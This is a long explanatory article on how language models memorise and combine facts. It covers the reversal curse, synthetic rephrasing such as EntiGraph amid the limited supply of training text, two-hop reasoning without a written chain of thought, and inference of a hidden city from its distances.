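For nearly unrelated vectors with a dot product of 0.03, the second score is 0.0009. The update changes what the model predicts after A but has almost no effect on what it predicts after B.

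A memory that scored pairs only by the dot product of their embeddings would not have this problem, because Φ(A) · Φ(B) is the same in either order. But the transformers that memorised large stars still needed both directions. The geometric storage that Ravfogel and colleagues describe is also one-way, because training on questions about a subject doesn't require the model to add the subject to an attribute's embedding.

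Berglund and colleagues give a similar explanation for real transformers, though they call it only a sketch. When a model trains on "A is B", the update may add information about B to the model's representation of A. It would make sense to add information about A to the representation of B as well, but the update is "myopic" because it depends on predicting B from A now, not on a question someone may ask later.

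Evidence from pretraining also suggests that models learn facts in one direction. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, estimated how much a given training text would change a model's probability for a particular answer. For "The first President of the United States was George Washington", the most influential texts consistently mentioned the office before the name. In the larger models, this held even when the wording varied a lot. According to Berglund and colleagues' summary, texts in the opposite order seemed to help only by making the answer's words more likely in general. Likewise, when a model translated English into Mandarin, texts with the Mandarin first had far less influence. These estimates rely on several approximations, and the models, which have up to 52 billion weights, are private.

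### Training in both directions

In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) added the missing prediction to training by showing models every text twice, once forwards and once backwards, while keeping names intact. "Tom Cruise is the son of Mary Lee Pfeiffer" would become "Mary Lee Pfeiffer of son the is Tom Cruise", so the model has to predict Tom Cruise from his mother's name. Models trained this way did far better on reversal tasks than models given ordinary training with the same amount of computation. The researchers argue that more web text alone won't solve the problem, because most names are rare and many facts about them will appear in only one order.

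Changing the training objective can also help. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) describes a way to fine-tune Llama to predict in both directions. This raised accuracy on one reversal test by about 70 percentage points.

These remedies may just teach the model the reverse as a second fact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared training methods in which models predict hidden words from the text on both sides. The models could reverse a fact only if they had been explicitly trained to predict the entity that answers the reverse question. Probes and the distances between internal representations suggested that the models stored the two directions separately, with little sign of one shared fact they could use either way.

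In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) kept ordinary next-token prediction and changed only the fine-tuning data. A model with a billion weights got about 50% of reversed facts right, compared with almost none after training on the forward facts alone. They also proved that even a one-layer transformer can learn to reverse facts from data of this kind. The reversal curse may therefore result from how models are ordinarily trained rather than from a fixed limit of models that read from left to right.

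### Recall or logic

The reversal curse is better evidence about what a model can recall than about how it reasons. GPT-3 inferred "B is A" when "A is B" was in its prompt. Berglund and colleagues also point out that models learn to predict what people write, so a model could in theory have worked out the reverse and still not produce it.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that swapping A and B is not valid for every relation, and that a fair test must use the proper inverse, such as "son of" for "mother of" when the child is male. Even then, the reversed question has several right answers if the mother has more than one son.

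People also find it harder to recall things backward, such as the alphabet from Z to A. But Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect as stark as the one they found in their experiment with invented people.

### Newer models

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they first gave it the original passage up to the answer. GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had stored 95 to 98% of the facts. They then asked questions without the passage, both in the order of the original text and in reverse.

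With its chain of thought switched off, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question followed the original order and 74% when the question reversed it. All the other models except Gemini 2.5 Flash also did worse in reverse. GPT-5's 9-point gap is much smaller than GPT-4's gap on celebrities' parents, but the two tests use very different facts.

In multiple-choice form, the reverse questions were no harder than the direct ones, and for nine models they were easier. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models know the link in both directions and only fail to recall it. The test doesn't quite support that, because the options include the answer. If the question is which band played its first concert at the Boardwalk club, and one option is Oasis, the model can start from "Oasis" and recall where the band first played, which is the direction it learned.

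A chain of thought could help in a similar way, by letting the model write down likely names and check each one. With thinking switched on, GPT-5 gained 12 points on direct questions and 19 on reverse ones, which cut the gap between them to 2 points. Calderon and colleagues suggest that thinking mainly helps a model find facts it has already stored. In models designed to reason, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the stored facts that they couldn't recall without it, but at most 20% of the facts they hadn't stored.

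These scores don't show that newer models can learn a fact in one direction and recall it in the other, because a fact from Wikipedia may appear elsewhere on the web in the opposite order. Nobody outside the companies can check the training text. Facts from little-read pages are less likely to have such duplicates, and they were harder to recall. Without a chain of thought, Gemini 3 Pro recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the most popular pages and 63.3% from the least popular. To settle the question, researchers would have to train one of these models on facts about invented people, each stated in only one order, as Berglund and colleagues did with GPT-3, and then test it with and without a chain of thought.

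## EntiGraph and the shortage of text

Models recall facts from popular pages best, and people have usually written about those facts in many ways. A fact in a company handbook or a little-read book may appear in only one sentence, which is rarely enough because models usually need to be trained on a fact many times to learn it. A developer can look for more text, train the model on the same text again, or have another model write about it.

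### How much text is left

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated how much public text there is and when language models will have used all of it. Their current figures are for 2024. They estimated that the searchable web holds 510 trillion tokens, with a range of 130 to 2,100 trillion, based on the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages. They judged that 10 to 40% of this text was good enough for training, and that training on that part repeatedly would be equivalent to having three to five times as much of it. These adjustments give an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

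The largest training sets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens, and their size had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach 58 trillion in 2026 and 330 trillion in 2028. The full forecast, which also allows for limits on computing power, has a median date of 2028 for using up the stock of text, with a range of 2026 to 2032. Villalobos and colleagues did not expect progress to stop then, because they thought developers would probably find other data or use data more efficiently.

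Disclosed training sets are smaller than this trend implies. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a training set of more than 32 trillion tokens, about 8% of the effective stock. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) reports 19.7 trillion, and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) reports 8.2 trillion. But some of the largest developers don't publish these numbers, so their training sets may be closer to the limit.

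The shortage is also uneven. Solar Open is designed mainly for Korean, but its training set has 1.1 trillion tokens of general Korean text and 13 trillion of general English. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists good code, mathematics and medical text as scarce too. The supply of web text also grows slowly, by 3% a year according to Kim, Kotha and colleagues in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), while the computation used for pretraining quadruples every year.

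### Reading the same text again

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to measure what repeated text is worth. A model with 8.7 billion weights that read 44 billion tokens four times finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion different tokens once. They fitted a formula for the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful:

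D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant of about 15. According to this formula, four passes are worth 3.7 times the original text and sixteen passes are worth 10.5 times. Any number of passes is worth at most 16 times the original text.

The formula can't describe a model that gets worse with more passes, although Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in some runs, including those with 44 passes. Kim and colleagues also saw it in models trained on only 200 million tokens. Both extra passes and extra weights eventually raised the loss on new text, because the models were fitting the details of the training text too closely. Much stronger weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, prevented this. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one, and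 with stronger decay, making the models larger kept improving them.

Kim and colleagues got a further gain by training several models on the same text and averaging their scores for the next token. The best loss from standard training was 3.75. They estimated that unlimited numbers of very large models would reach 3.17, and that standard training would need 5.17 times as much text to match this. That figure is an extrapolation, but five models with 1.4 billion weights each did as well as standard training would with nearly four times the text. They tested up to 1.6 billion tokens and expect the advantage to persist with more, but this is far from certain because current training sets are thousands of times larger.

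### One wording or five

These experiments mostly measured the loss, and a model can have a very low loss on a text without being able to use the facts in it. Allen-Zhu and Li showed this with six-sentence biographies of 100,000 invented people, in which each sentence gave one detail. After pretraining a small model on the biographies, they trained it further on questions about half the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" They then asked it the same questions about the other half.

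| Biographies in the training text | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One per person, sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| The same sentences, shuffled once | 4.4% |
| The same sentences, in five random orders | 70% |
| Five different wordings, in a fixed order | 41% |
| Five different wordings, shuffled | 96.6% |

The model in the first row could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly, but its best result was 33%, on birth dates, which always came straight after the name. A larger model that saw each biography 1,350 times also failed, so more repetition did not make up for the lack of variety.

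Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find out at which points in a biography the model's internal state contained facts about the person. When the model had been trained on one fixed version of each biography, a probe could identify the employer almost every time just before the employer's name, but only about 2% of the time at earlier points. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from the details before it, such as the birth date and university. This works well for reciting a biography, because a birth date and birth city together identify almost everyone, but it doesn't help with a question that gives only the name.

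When five wordings appeared in shuffled order, the name was the only clue that always came before the employer. A probe could then extract all six facts almost perfectly before the text had stated any of them. Geva and colleagues found that real language models also gather facts about a subject at the end of its name.

Adding questions to pretraining can also help, even without varied wording. When Allen-Zhu and Li included questions about half of the people from the start of pretraining, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person. But questions made up 80% of the training entries, far more than in ordinary training text. They also found that giving some people many biographies made the facts about everyone else easier to extract. Web text that describes famous people in many ways may therefore help models use facts about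 obscure people.

### Writing out the relations

In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) used a method called EntiGraph to produce this kind of variety for a small collection of documents. GPT-4 first reads an article and lists the people, places and concepts in it. It then receives the article again with two or three items from the list and writes about how they are related in that article. An article with 20 items has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, so even a short article can yield a great deal of text. The collection had 265 articles and short books, containing 1.3 million tokens. GPT-4 turned them into 455 million tokens, about 350 times as many.

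The team trained Llama 3 8B on the new text, then asked it 4,609 multiple-choice questions. Each question had four options and named the article and its author.

| Model | Without the articles | With the articles |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 39.5% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3 8B after EntiGraph training | 56.2% | 62.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 44.8% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 51.3% | 86.1% |

In the last column, a search system supplied passages to the two Llama models, while the GPT models received the whole document. EntiGraph training raised accuracy by 16.7 points, or 80% of the 20.9 points that Llama 3 gained from having passages to read. GPT-4 scored 86.1%, however, so a stronger reader would have got much more out of the articles. The search system also helped the EntiGraph-trained model, so training didn't fully replace access to the text.

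Training Llama 3 on the original articles alone made it worse. Yang and colleagues suggest that so much narrow text may have harmed its general English, and that stating each fact only once leads to problems such as the reversal curse. Plain paraphrases gave clearly lower accuracy than EntiGraph text, and adding more of them helped less. The team stopped at 38 million tokens of paraphrases, so they didn't test whether 455 million would have matched EntiGraph's accuracy. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which presents the EntiGraph work again, still reports that the value of further paraphrases fell quickly.

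The model could also relate articles that GPT-4 had never discussed together. After training it to follow instructions, the team asked it to compare David Plotz's commentaries on American dentistry and the film *Fight Club*, and it described a difference in style. The team calls this single example artificial, and a model could say something plausible about style without knowing either article well.

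### New facts or a new arrangement

According to Yang and colleagues, EntiGraph adds no facts to the articles and only rearranges the ones already there. Suppose one page of an article mentions that fluoride reduced tooth decay, and another that dentists with fewer cavities to fill turned to cosmetic work. A model trained on the article may learn both facts but not the connection between fluoride and cosmetic dentistry. GPT-4 has the whole article in its context, so it can work out the connection and write it down. Llama 3 then only has to learn the stated connection, instead of joining the two facts in its weights.

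Yang and colleagues turned this into a mathematical model, in which the source is a set of links between entities and the trained model knows only the links in its training text. At each step, the writer picks two entities at random. If a chain of links leads from the first to the second, the writer adds a direct link from the first to every entity on the chain. After t steps, the share of all possible links that the trained model knows is approximately

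p + C × [1 − Σ μ(k) × (1 − aₖ)^t]

Here p is the share of links stated in the source, and C limits how many more the writer can derive from it. The derivable links fall into groups. Group k makes up a share μ(k) of them, and each link in it has a chance aₖ of being added at any step. If that chance is 1 in 100 for easy links and 1 in 10,000 for hard ones, a hundred steps will add 63% of the easy links but only 1% of the hard ones. Adding 63% of the hard ones takes 10,000 steps. Accuracy should therefore rise quickly, then slowly, and level off once the writer has added every derivable link.

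In the experiment, each doubling of the EntiGraph text added roughly the same number of percentage points, up to the full 455 million tokens. The formula fits these results closely, but many other curves that rise and flatten would too, so the fit is weak evidence for the explanation. The assumption that a model learns only the links stated in its training text is also too strict in general, because the transformers that memorised large stars could predict the first step of a path although no text had linked it to the leaf.

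Llama 3 may also have learned some of what GPT-4 already knew. Yang and colleagues reply that Llama 3 ended up scoring higher than GPT-4 when neither could consult the articles, so GPT-4's prior knowledge can't explain the whole gain. It could still explain part of it, and GPT-4 is also better than Llama 3 at working out what an article implies. A stricter test would have Llama 3 write its own training text, which Yang and colleagues said their method did not yet allow.

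### Whether models degrade on their own output

Training on generated text can also do harm. Suppose people use a phrase once in every 10,000 sentences, and a model has learned to use it equally often. A sample of 10,000 sentences from this model will lack the phrase 37% of the time, and a new model trained only on a sample without the phrase can't learn it. If each new model learns from the last one's output, more and more rare phrases disappear. Researchers call this model collapse. Villalobos and colleagues cite work by Shumailov and colleagues in which this repeated training made the output increasingly uniform and unrealistic.

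Mixing in human text appears to prevent much of the damage. Kim and colleagues had a model with 300 million weights generate text without any prompt, then trained a new model of the same size on this text together with the original 200 million tokens. The new model reached a loss of about 3.43, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size trained on the original text alone. The generated text added no outside information, so the new model must have made better use of the original text. Kim and colleagues think this works like averaging two models that have each picked up different features of the text.

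This evidence comes from one round of training with small models. The mix of real and synthetic text also matters, and *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) warns that a model can overfit to synthetic text if it sees too little real text. EntiGraph has an advantage because GPT-4 is given the source text when it writes. Yang and colleagues checked some of its output by hand and found no factual errors, but they expect more invented relations with harder material, such as research papers.

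### What developers do in practice

Developers now filter out some generated text and produce trillions of tokens of their own. DeepSeek removes mass-produced and templated pages from its web data to reduce the risk of model collapse. A data firm generated more than 8 trillion tokens for Arcee's Trinity Large model, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). About 6.5 trillion of these were rephrased web text. Solar Open's training set includes 4.5 trillion synthetic tokens, and the synthetic share reached 64% in the later phases of training.

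Poor generated text can also get past quality filters. Nvidia used an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to rephrase web pages and to translate foreign ones into English. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that the filters gave high scores to some uninformative translations, such as advertisements and everyday conversations, and that the team noticed only after training had begun. Such mistakes could spread because developers share data. About 70% of the 12.5 trillion training tokens in *Motif 3* (2026) came from Nvidia's published collections.

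Some direct comparisons test whether synthetic text helps, which its heavy use alone doesn't show. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a test in which adding synthetic legal text to the pretraining of a smaller model raised its average score on legal questions from 64.6 to 74.7. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports substantial gains from giving 10% of further training to Indian languages, partly through translated text, and smaller additional gains from larger shares.

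Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, generated over a trillion tokens to compare ways of rewriting web pages. Pages rewritten as tables, mathematics problems, lists of questions and answers, or tutorials worked better than carefully selected web text. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's results, since these formats change the order and wording of the facts. The choice of original text to mix with the rewritten text also made a substantial difference. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) found that, for models with 1.1 and 2 billion weights, synthetic text based on a limited set of human text could work better than the same amount of fresh human text.

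Synthetic data has done less well as a warm-up before ordinary pretraining. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) found that it can help when natural text is scarce and the extra computation is not counted. When total computation was held equal, training on natural text did as well or better in every case.

The source material also limits what a model can learn from synthetic text. *It's All Training* (2026) describes models trained entirely on synthetic text generated from a set of seed texts. When asked about people and things outside the seeds, one of these models declined to answer 67% of the time, compared with 7% for a similar model trained on web text. The researchers count this as a strength, because the model recognises the limits of its knowledge. But a developer who wants the model to know about something outside the seeds still has to find a text that mentions it.

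## Dallas, Texas, Austin and the joining of two facts

EntiGraph text states the connections between facts, so the smaller model doesn't have to join them itself. Joining two facts stored in its weights is much harder for a model, at least when it has to answer immediately. A typical test is to ask for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model needs to know that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Researchers call this a two-hop question and call Texas, which the question doesn't mention, the bridge entity.

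Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" without writing any reasoning first. But Dallas and Austin appear together in many texts, so the model could have learned this answer without using the fact that Dallas is in Texas.

### Texas inside the model

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Haiku arrives at the answer. Single neurons are hard to interpret because each responds to many unrelated things. The team therefore built a replacement model, using a method that *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) describes in detail. It imitates Haiku's feed-forward parts with 30 million features. Only a few of these are active at any time, and many respond to one recognisable concept. The attention patterns come unchanged from Haiku.

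The team then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. They drew the results as an attribution graph, in which arrows show which features influence which. In the Dallas graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and the word "capital" activated features that favour naming a capital city. Together, the Texas and capital features raised the probability of "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut from Dallas directly to features that favour the word "Austin".

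An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so the team tested its conclusions on Haiku itself. They pushed the Texas features to minus twice their normal activity and switched on features recorded from a similar question about another place, such as Oakland for California. If the answer depends on the bridge entity, it should change to the capital of the new place. Before the swap, Haiku gave "Austin" a probability of 98%. These are the results from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* after it:

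| In place of Texas | Strength | Top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

This is good evidence that Haiku uses the bridge entity, since the answer changed as predicted all five times. The places that are not US states needed a stronger intervention, perhaps because they fit less naturally into the steps Haiku uses for this question.

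The swaps are weaker evidence about how much the shortcut contributes. Dallas was still in the prompt, and its direct connection to "Austin" was too weak to preserve the original answer. But the team had forced the Texas features far below their normal range and amplified the new ones, which could override a shortcut that contributes a good deal in ordinary use.

The method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and the team chose its published examples from those. So the Dallas case shows that a language model can join two facts internally, but not how often it does.

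### Why the order of the layers matters

A transformer passes each token through its layers once, in a fixed order. If it identifies Texas in layer 20, it can look up the capital of Texas only in later layers, so it cannot use a fact stored in layer 10.

The lookup memory from earlier sections shows the problem. Suppose that an early layer has the table W₁ and a later layer has W₂, and leave out the relations. If W₁ = Φ(Dallas)Φ(Texas)ᵀ and W₂ = Φ(Texas)Φ(Austin)ᵀ, the score for "Austin" after "Dallas" is

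Φ(Dallas)ᵀ W₁ W₂ Φ(Austin) = 1

Exchanging the two tables makes the score a product of three dot products between unrelated embeddings. If each is 0.03, the score is 0.000027. The model still has both facts and could answer a separate question about either.

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for this order in six open models with 7 to 70 billion weights. One of their prompts was "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To find out which entity a vector represented, they copied it into another prompt, in which the model had to describe Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio, Samsung and then a fourth item. If the model then described John Lennon, they concluded that the vector represented him.

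In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge entity first appeared at the end of "Imagine", around layer 9 on average. The final answer appeared at the last token of the question, around layer 14. In questions that the model got wrong although it knew both facts, the bridge entity appeared later, around layer 12.

If the model fails because it has run out of suitable layers, extra layers should help. Biran and colleagues took a vector from a later layer, put it into an earlier layer at the same position and let the model continue from there. This corrected between 32% and 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the position.

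Those percentages are generous, because the researchers counted a question as corrected if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs, and they had to check the answer to know which ones worked. Even so, many of these models clearly had the facts they needed and could have used them with a second pass through the same layers.

Later work suggests a less orderly process. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) argues that recall builds up across tokens as well as layers, because the accumulated context can let the model recall a later fact before it has worked through the earlier steps. It is unclear how much this affects the final answer, though it seems to matter more in weaker models and on longer questions.

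In July 2026, Anthropic's researchers published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which again examined the middle layers. According to Dehaene and Naccache's *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), this work found a band of intermediate layers containing representations that the model can report. An unspoken "Texas" could well be among them. But a model might be able to report an intermediate result without using it for the next step, so the swap with California remains the more direct evidence.

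### Two invented facts

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided shortcuts by inventing 693 chains of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They wrote each question and answer in 30 ways. For 450 of the chains, the training text also included the two-hop question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", answered both with and without intermediate reasoning. For the other 243, it included only the separate facts. They trained four models on this text, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, then asked the two-hop questions about the 243 chains.

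All four models could state the individual facts and usually answered the two-hop questions correctly when they could write out the intermediate step. Without writing it out, they did no better than chance. The two models whose loss the team could measure gave the correct city no higher probability than a city taken from another question.

The wrong order of layers can't be the only reason. If each fact ended up in a random layer, the order would be right about half the time, so accuracy should have been near 50%. The team also forced the right order in Llama 3 8B by training the first facts into layers 0 to 12 and the second facts into layers 12 to 24, but accuracy did not improve. Rewarding the model for representing the bridge entity in layer 10 did not help either, because it learned to do so only for the questions it had trained on.

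Balesni and colleagues suspect a mismatch in how the model represents the bridge entity. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to form a vector that makes it write "Hay". To look up Hay's birthplace, the later layers need the kind of vector the model forms when it reads "Hay". The training text doesn't force these two vectors to match. A chain of thought solves this because the model writes "Hay" and then reads it.

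Two later studies support this idea. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) adds a trivial task to the training data, in which the model maps each bridge entity to itself. This task ties the entity's output form to its input form, and small transformers trained with it could join facts they had learned separately. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) gives a similar explanation for fine-tuned language models, in which training stores a fact as an answer to give, while the second step needs an entity to read. When the researchers stored new facts in the form the model reads, the model joined them more often than it joined facts it already knew.

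Models can also join an invented fact to a real one. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B that an invented person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, had Scala as her favourite programming language, then asked who created her favourite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly. It could supply the real second fact about 65% of the time, so it succeeded on roughly a third of the questions it might have been able to answer.

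### Joining facts long after memorising them

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers from scratch on 40,000 random facts, 20 for each of 2,000 entities. The training data contained every fact and many two-hop combinations of facts. The researchers kept 5% of the facts out of these combinations.

After about 14,000 steps, an eight-layer model had learned its training data almost perfectly, but its accuracy on new combinations of the other 95% of facts was at most 9.2%. After roughly 50 times as many steps, its accuracy on these combinations was close to 100%, another case of grokking. But the model could not combine the facts that had appeared only on their own, even after two million steps.

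Wang and colleagues explain the delay by the number of facts the model has to store. The experiment had 7.2 training combinations for each fact in the larger group, so memorising everything would take about 314,000 entries. A model that joins facts needs at most 80,000, because it stores no more than two copies of each fact, one in the lower layers for first steps and one in the upper layers for second steps. Memorising is quicker to learn, but weight decay and the general tendencies of training eventually favour the smaller solution.

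The ratio of combinations to facts mattered more than the total amount of data. With 18 combinations per fact, the model reached 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished fitting its training data. Experiments that swapped activity between inputs also supported the explanation, because they showed that the bridge entity's influence on the answer grew strongly during the long second phase.

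The two-copy arrangement also explains what the model couldn't do, because nothing in training pushed it to store a fact in its upper layers unless that fact had served as a second step. The facts in Balesni and colleagues' 243 test chains had appeared only separately in training, which may be why their models failed. By contrast, the real fact about Scala's creator has probably appeared in many contexts in ordinary text. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) also reports that models joined facts reliably when the second step resembled those in training, and always failed when it didn't. In the failures, the lower layers identified the bridge entity correctly, but the upper layers had learned mainly to turn it into an output.

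Reusing the same weights in several layers should help, because a fact would then be available for both steps. This recurrent training substantially improved the results in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. But *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) found that models with shared weights may still fail to apply what they have learned to new facts. It also questions whether the long second phase of training creates a new way of reasoning, because on familiar kinds of data, models used the same internal path before and after grokking. The extra training seemed to connect more of the memorised facts to that path.

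### Ruling out shortcuts

Outsiders can't search the training text of most models, so they can't easily tell what share of correct answers come from shortcuts. Balesni and colleagues judge from earlier work that memorised answers explain most, but not all, of models' success on questions about real facts.

Biran and colleagues tested for shortcuts by removing parts of the question. If a model completes "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono", it doesn't need both steps. For Llama 3 8B, this check removed about 10,500 of the 82,020 questions. The check would miss a shortcut if the model's training text stated that the performer of "Imagine" was married to Yoko Ono, because the model might need the whole question to recall that sentence.

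In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues apply a stricter control by leaving out any question whose first entity and answer may have appeared in the same training text. One of their examples of the problem is a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, which often appears with her name on the web for other reasons. The Dallas question would also fail this check, even though the swaps show that Haiku uses Texas to answer it.

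Invented facts avoid the problem only if they stay in separate documents. Balesni and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B could answer some two-hop questions when both facts had appeared in the same training document. But a document that mentions Russ, then Hay, then Showing also trains the model to predict "Showing" with "Russ" in its context. The researchers suggest this as a possible explanation, so the success may come from another shortcut. The questions about Nadia Hassan-Virtanen are better evidence, since no text had linked her to the creator of Scala.

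### Two and three steps in newer models

Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested newer models on combinations of real facts that nobody is likely to have written about. One question was who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. Rubidium is element 37, so the answer is the 1937 winner, Roger Martin du Gard. Always giving the most common answer to a type of question would score below 5%. The models had to answer immediately, although in some tests the prompt included filler after the question, a count from 1 to 300.

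| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60% | 34% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that connects Dallas to Austin through Texas, did very badly on the two-hop questions. For the newer models, not knowing the facts was not the main obstacle. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-step questions, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could write out its reasoning.

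Gemini's scores are less certain because users can't switch off its reasoning. Greenblatt started the answer for the model and marked any response wrong if it included reasoning. He estimates a bit under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning seriously inflated the results.

It is surprising that filler helps so much, because it doesn't give the model more layers. Every filler token passes through the same layers as the question, so the model can do more calculations in parallel but not a longer sequence of them. The models may use the extra positions to recall several possible facts at once. Repeating the question worked about as well, perhaps because the model can process the first part again after reading the end.

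Recalling facts side by side is also easier than recalling them in sequence. Gemini 3 Pro was right 89% of the time when asked to add two numerical facts, such as uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death, but only 36% of the time when asked to name the element whose atomic number equalled such a sum.

All the models Greenblatt tested fell to chance or close to it on four-hop questions. If Gemini joined any two steps successfully 60% of the time, it should get 36% of three-hop questions right, close to the measured 34%, and 22% of four-hop questions. The measured drop at four hops is sharper, as one would expect if the model runs out of layers, though the longer questions may also be harder in other ways.

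*ImplicitHop* (2026) reports a similar limit in recent DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models. With reasoning switched off, they answered 37 to 64% of two-hop questions about facts they had been shown to know, and at most 12% of questions with four or more hops. When the prompt supplied the facts, under invented names and mixed with 16 false trails, all three scored at least 94% on questions of up to three hops. At six hops, Kimi scored 29% and the other two fell to chance. (A model that has memorised a large star can manage more steps than this, but all the nodes on an arm share the same answer.)

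Even joining facts in the prompt takes a good deal of training. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, published in November 2026, Allen-Zhu gave models three people's birth years, said that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them, and asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. No model reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing, although the largest had 8 billion weights and had trained on a trillion tokens. The models in *ImplicitHop* that succeed at this kind of task are much larger and have had extensive post-training, so the comparison doesn't show whether size or post-training made the difference.

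## Inferring an unnamed city from its distances

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can infer a fact that no training document states, whereas in the two-hop experiments the training text stated each fact the model had to combine. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on distances between known cities and a place called only "City 50337", then asked which city it was. Without distances in the prompt or chain of thought, the models could often identify the city as Paris and pick out a dish eaten there.

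The team calls this inductive out-of-context reasoning. The evidence is not in the prompt when the model answers, and no single training example reveals the answer.

### Five thousand clues about Paris

One training example might give the distance from City 50337 to Istanbul as 2,300 km. That distance alone doesn't identify the city, because Paris and Amsterdam are both about that far from Istanbul. Several distances together can identify it, as an example on a flat map shows. Suppose a hidden town lies 5 km from each of three known towns, at (0, 0), (6, 0) and (3, 9). The first two distances leave only (3, 4) and (3, −4) as possible locations. The third rules out (3, −4), which is 13 km from (3, 9).

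The team replaced the names of five cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) with random numbers. It compared each with 500 known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that no close neighbour would make the answer obvious. Each example was a question about the distance or compass direction between two cities, in one of five wordings. Including a few comparisons between hidden cities, there were 5,045 examples for each hidden city. The team added random errors of up to 200 km to the distances, so the model couldn't just match them to figures it had memorised. But it stated in every prompt that a GPS company had given ID numbers to real cities, so the model didn't have to work out that the number stood for a city.

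After training, GPT-3.5's estimates of distances to other faraway cities were typically off by 283 km. It named the hidden city correctly 56% of the time, averaged over ten training runs. When choosing among five dishes, four of them from nearby countries, it assigned the correct one a probability of 57%. For Paris, the options included boeuf bourguignon and beef Wellington.

Using famous cities raised GPT-3.5's score, which would probably be well below 56% for an ordinary town. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even when the training examples included distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city.

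### Coins, functions and hidden bits

Treutlein and colleagues designed four other tasks on the same plan:

| What the model had to infer | One training example | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The city behind a number | Its distance to Lima | Named the city 56% of the time |
| The bias of a coin | One flip | Some success with the direction of the bias, but could not tell biased coins from fair ones |
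| A named function, such as x/3 rounded down | An input of 16 gives 5 | Wrote a correct definition 43% of the time |
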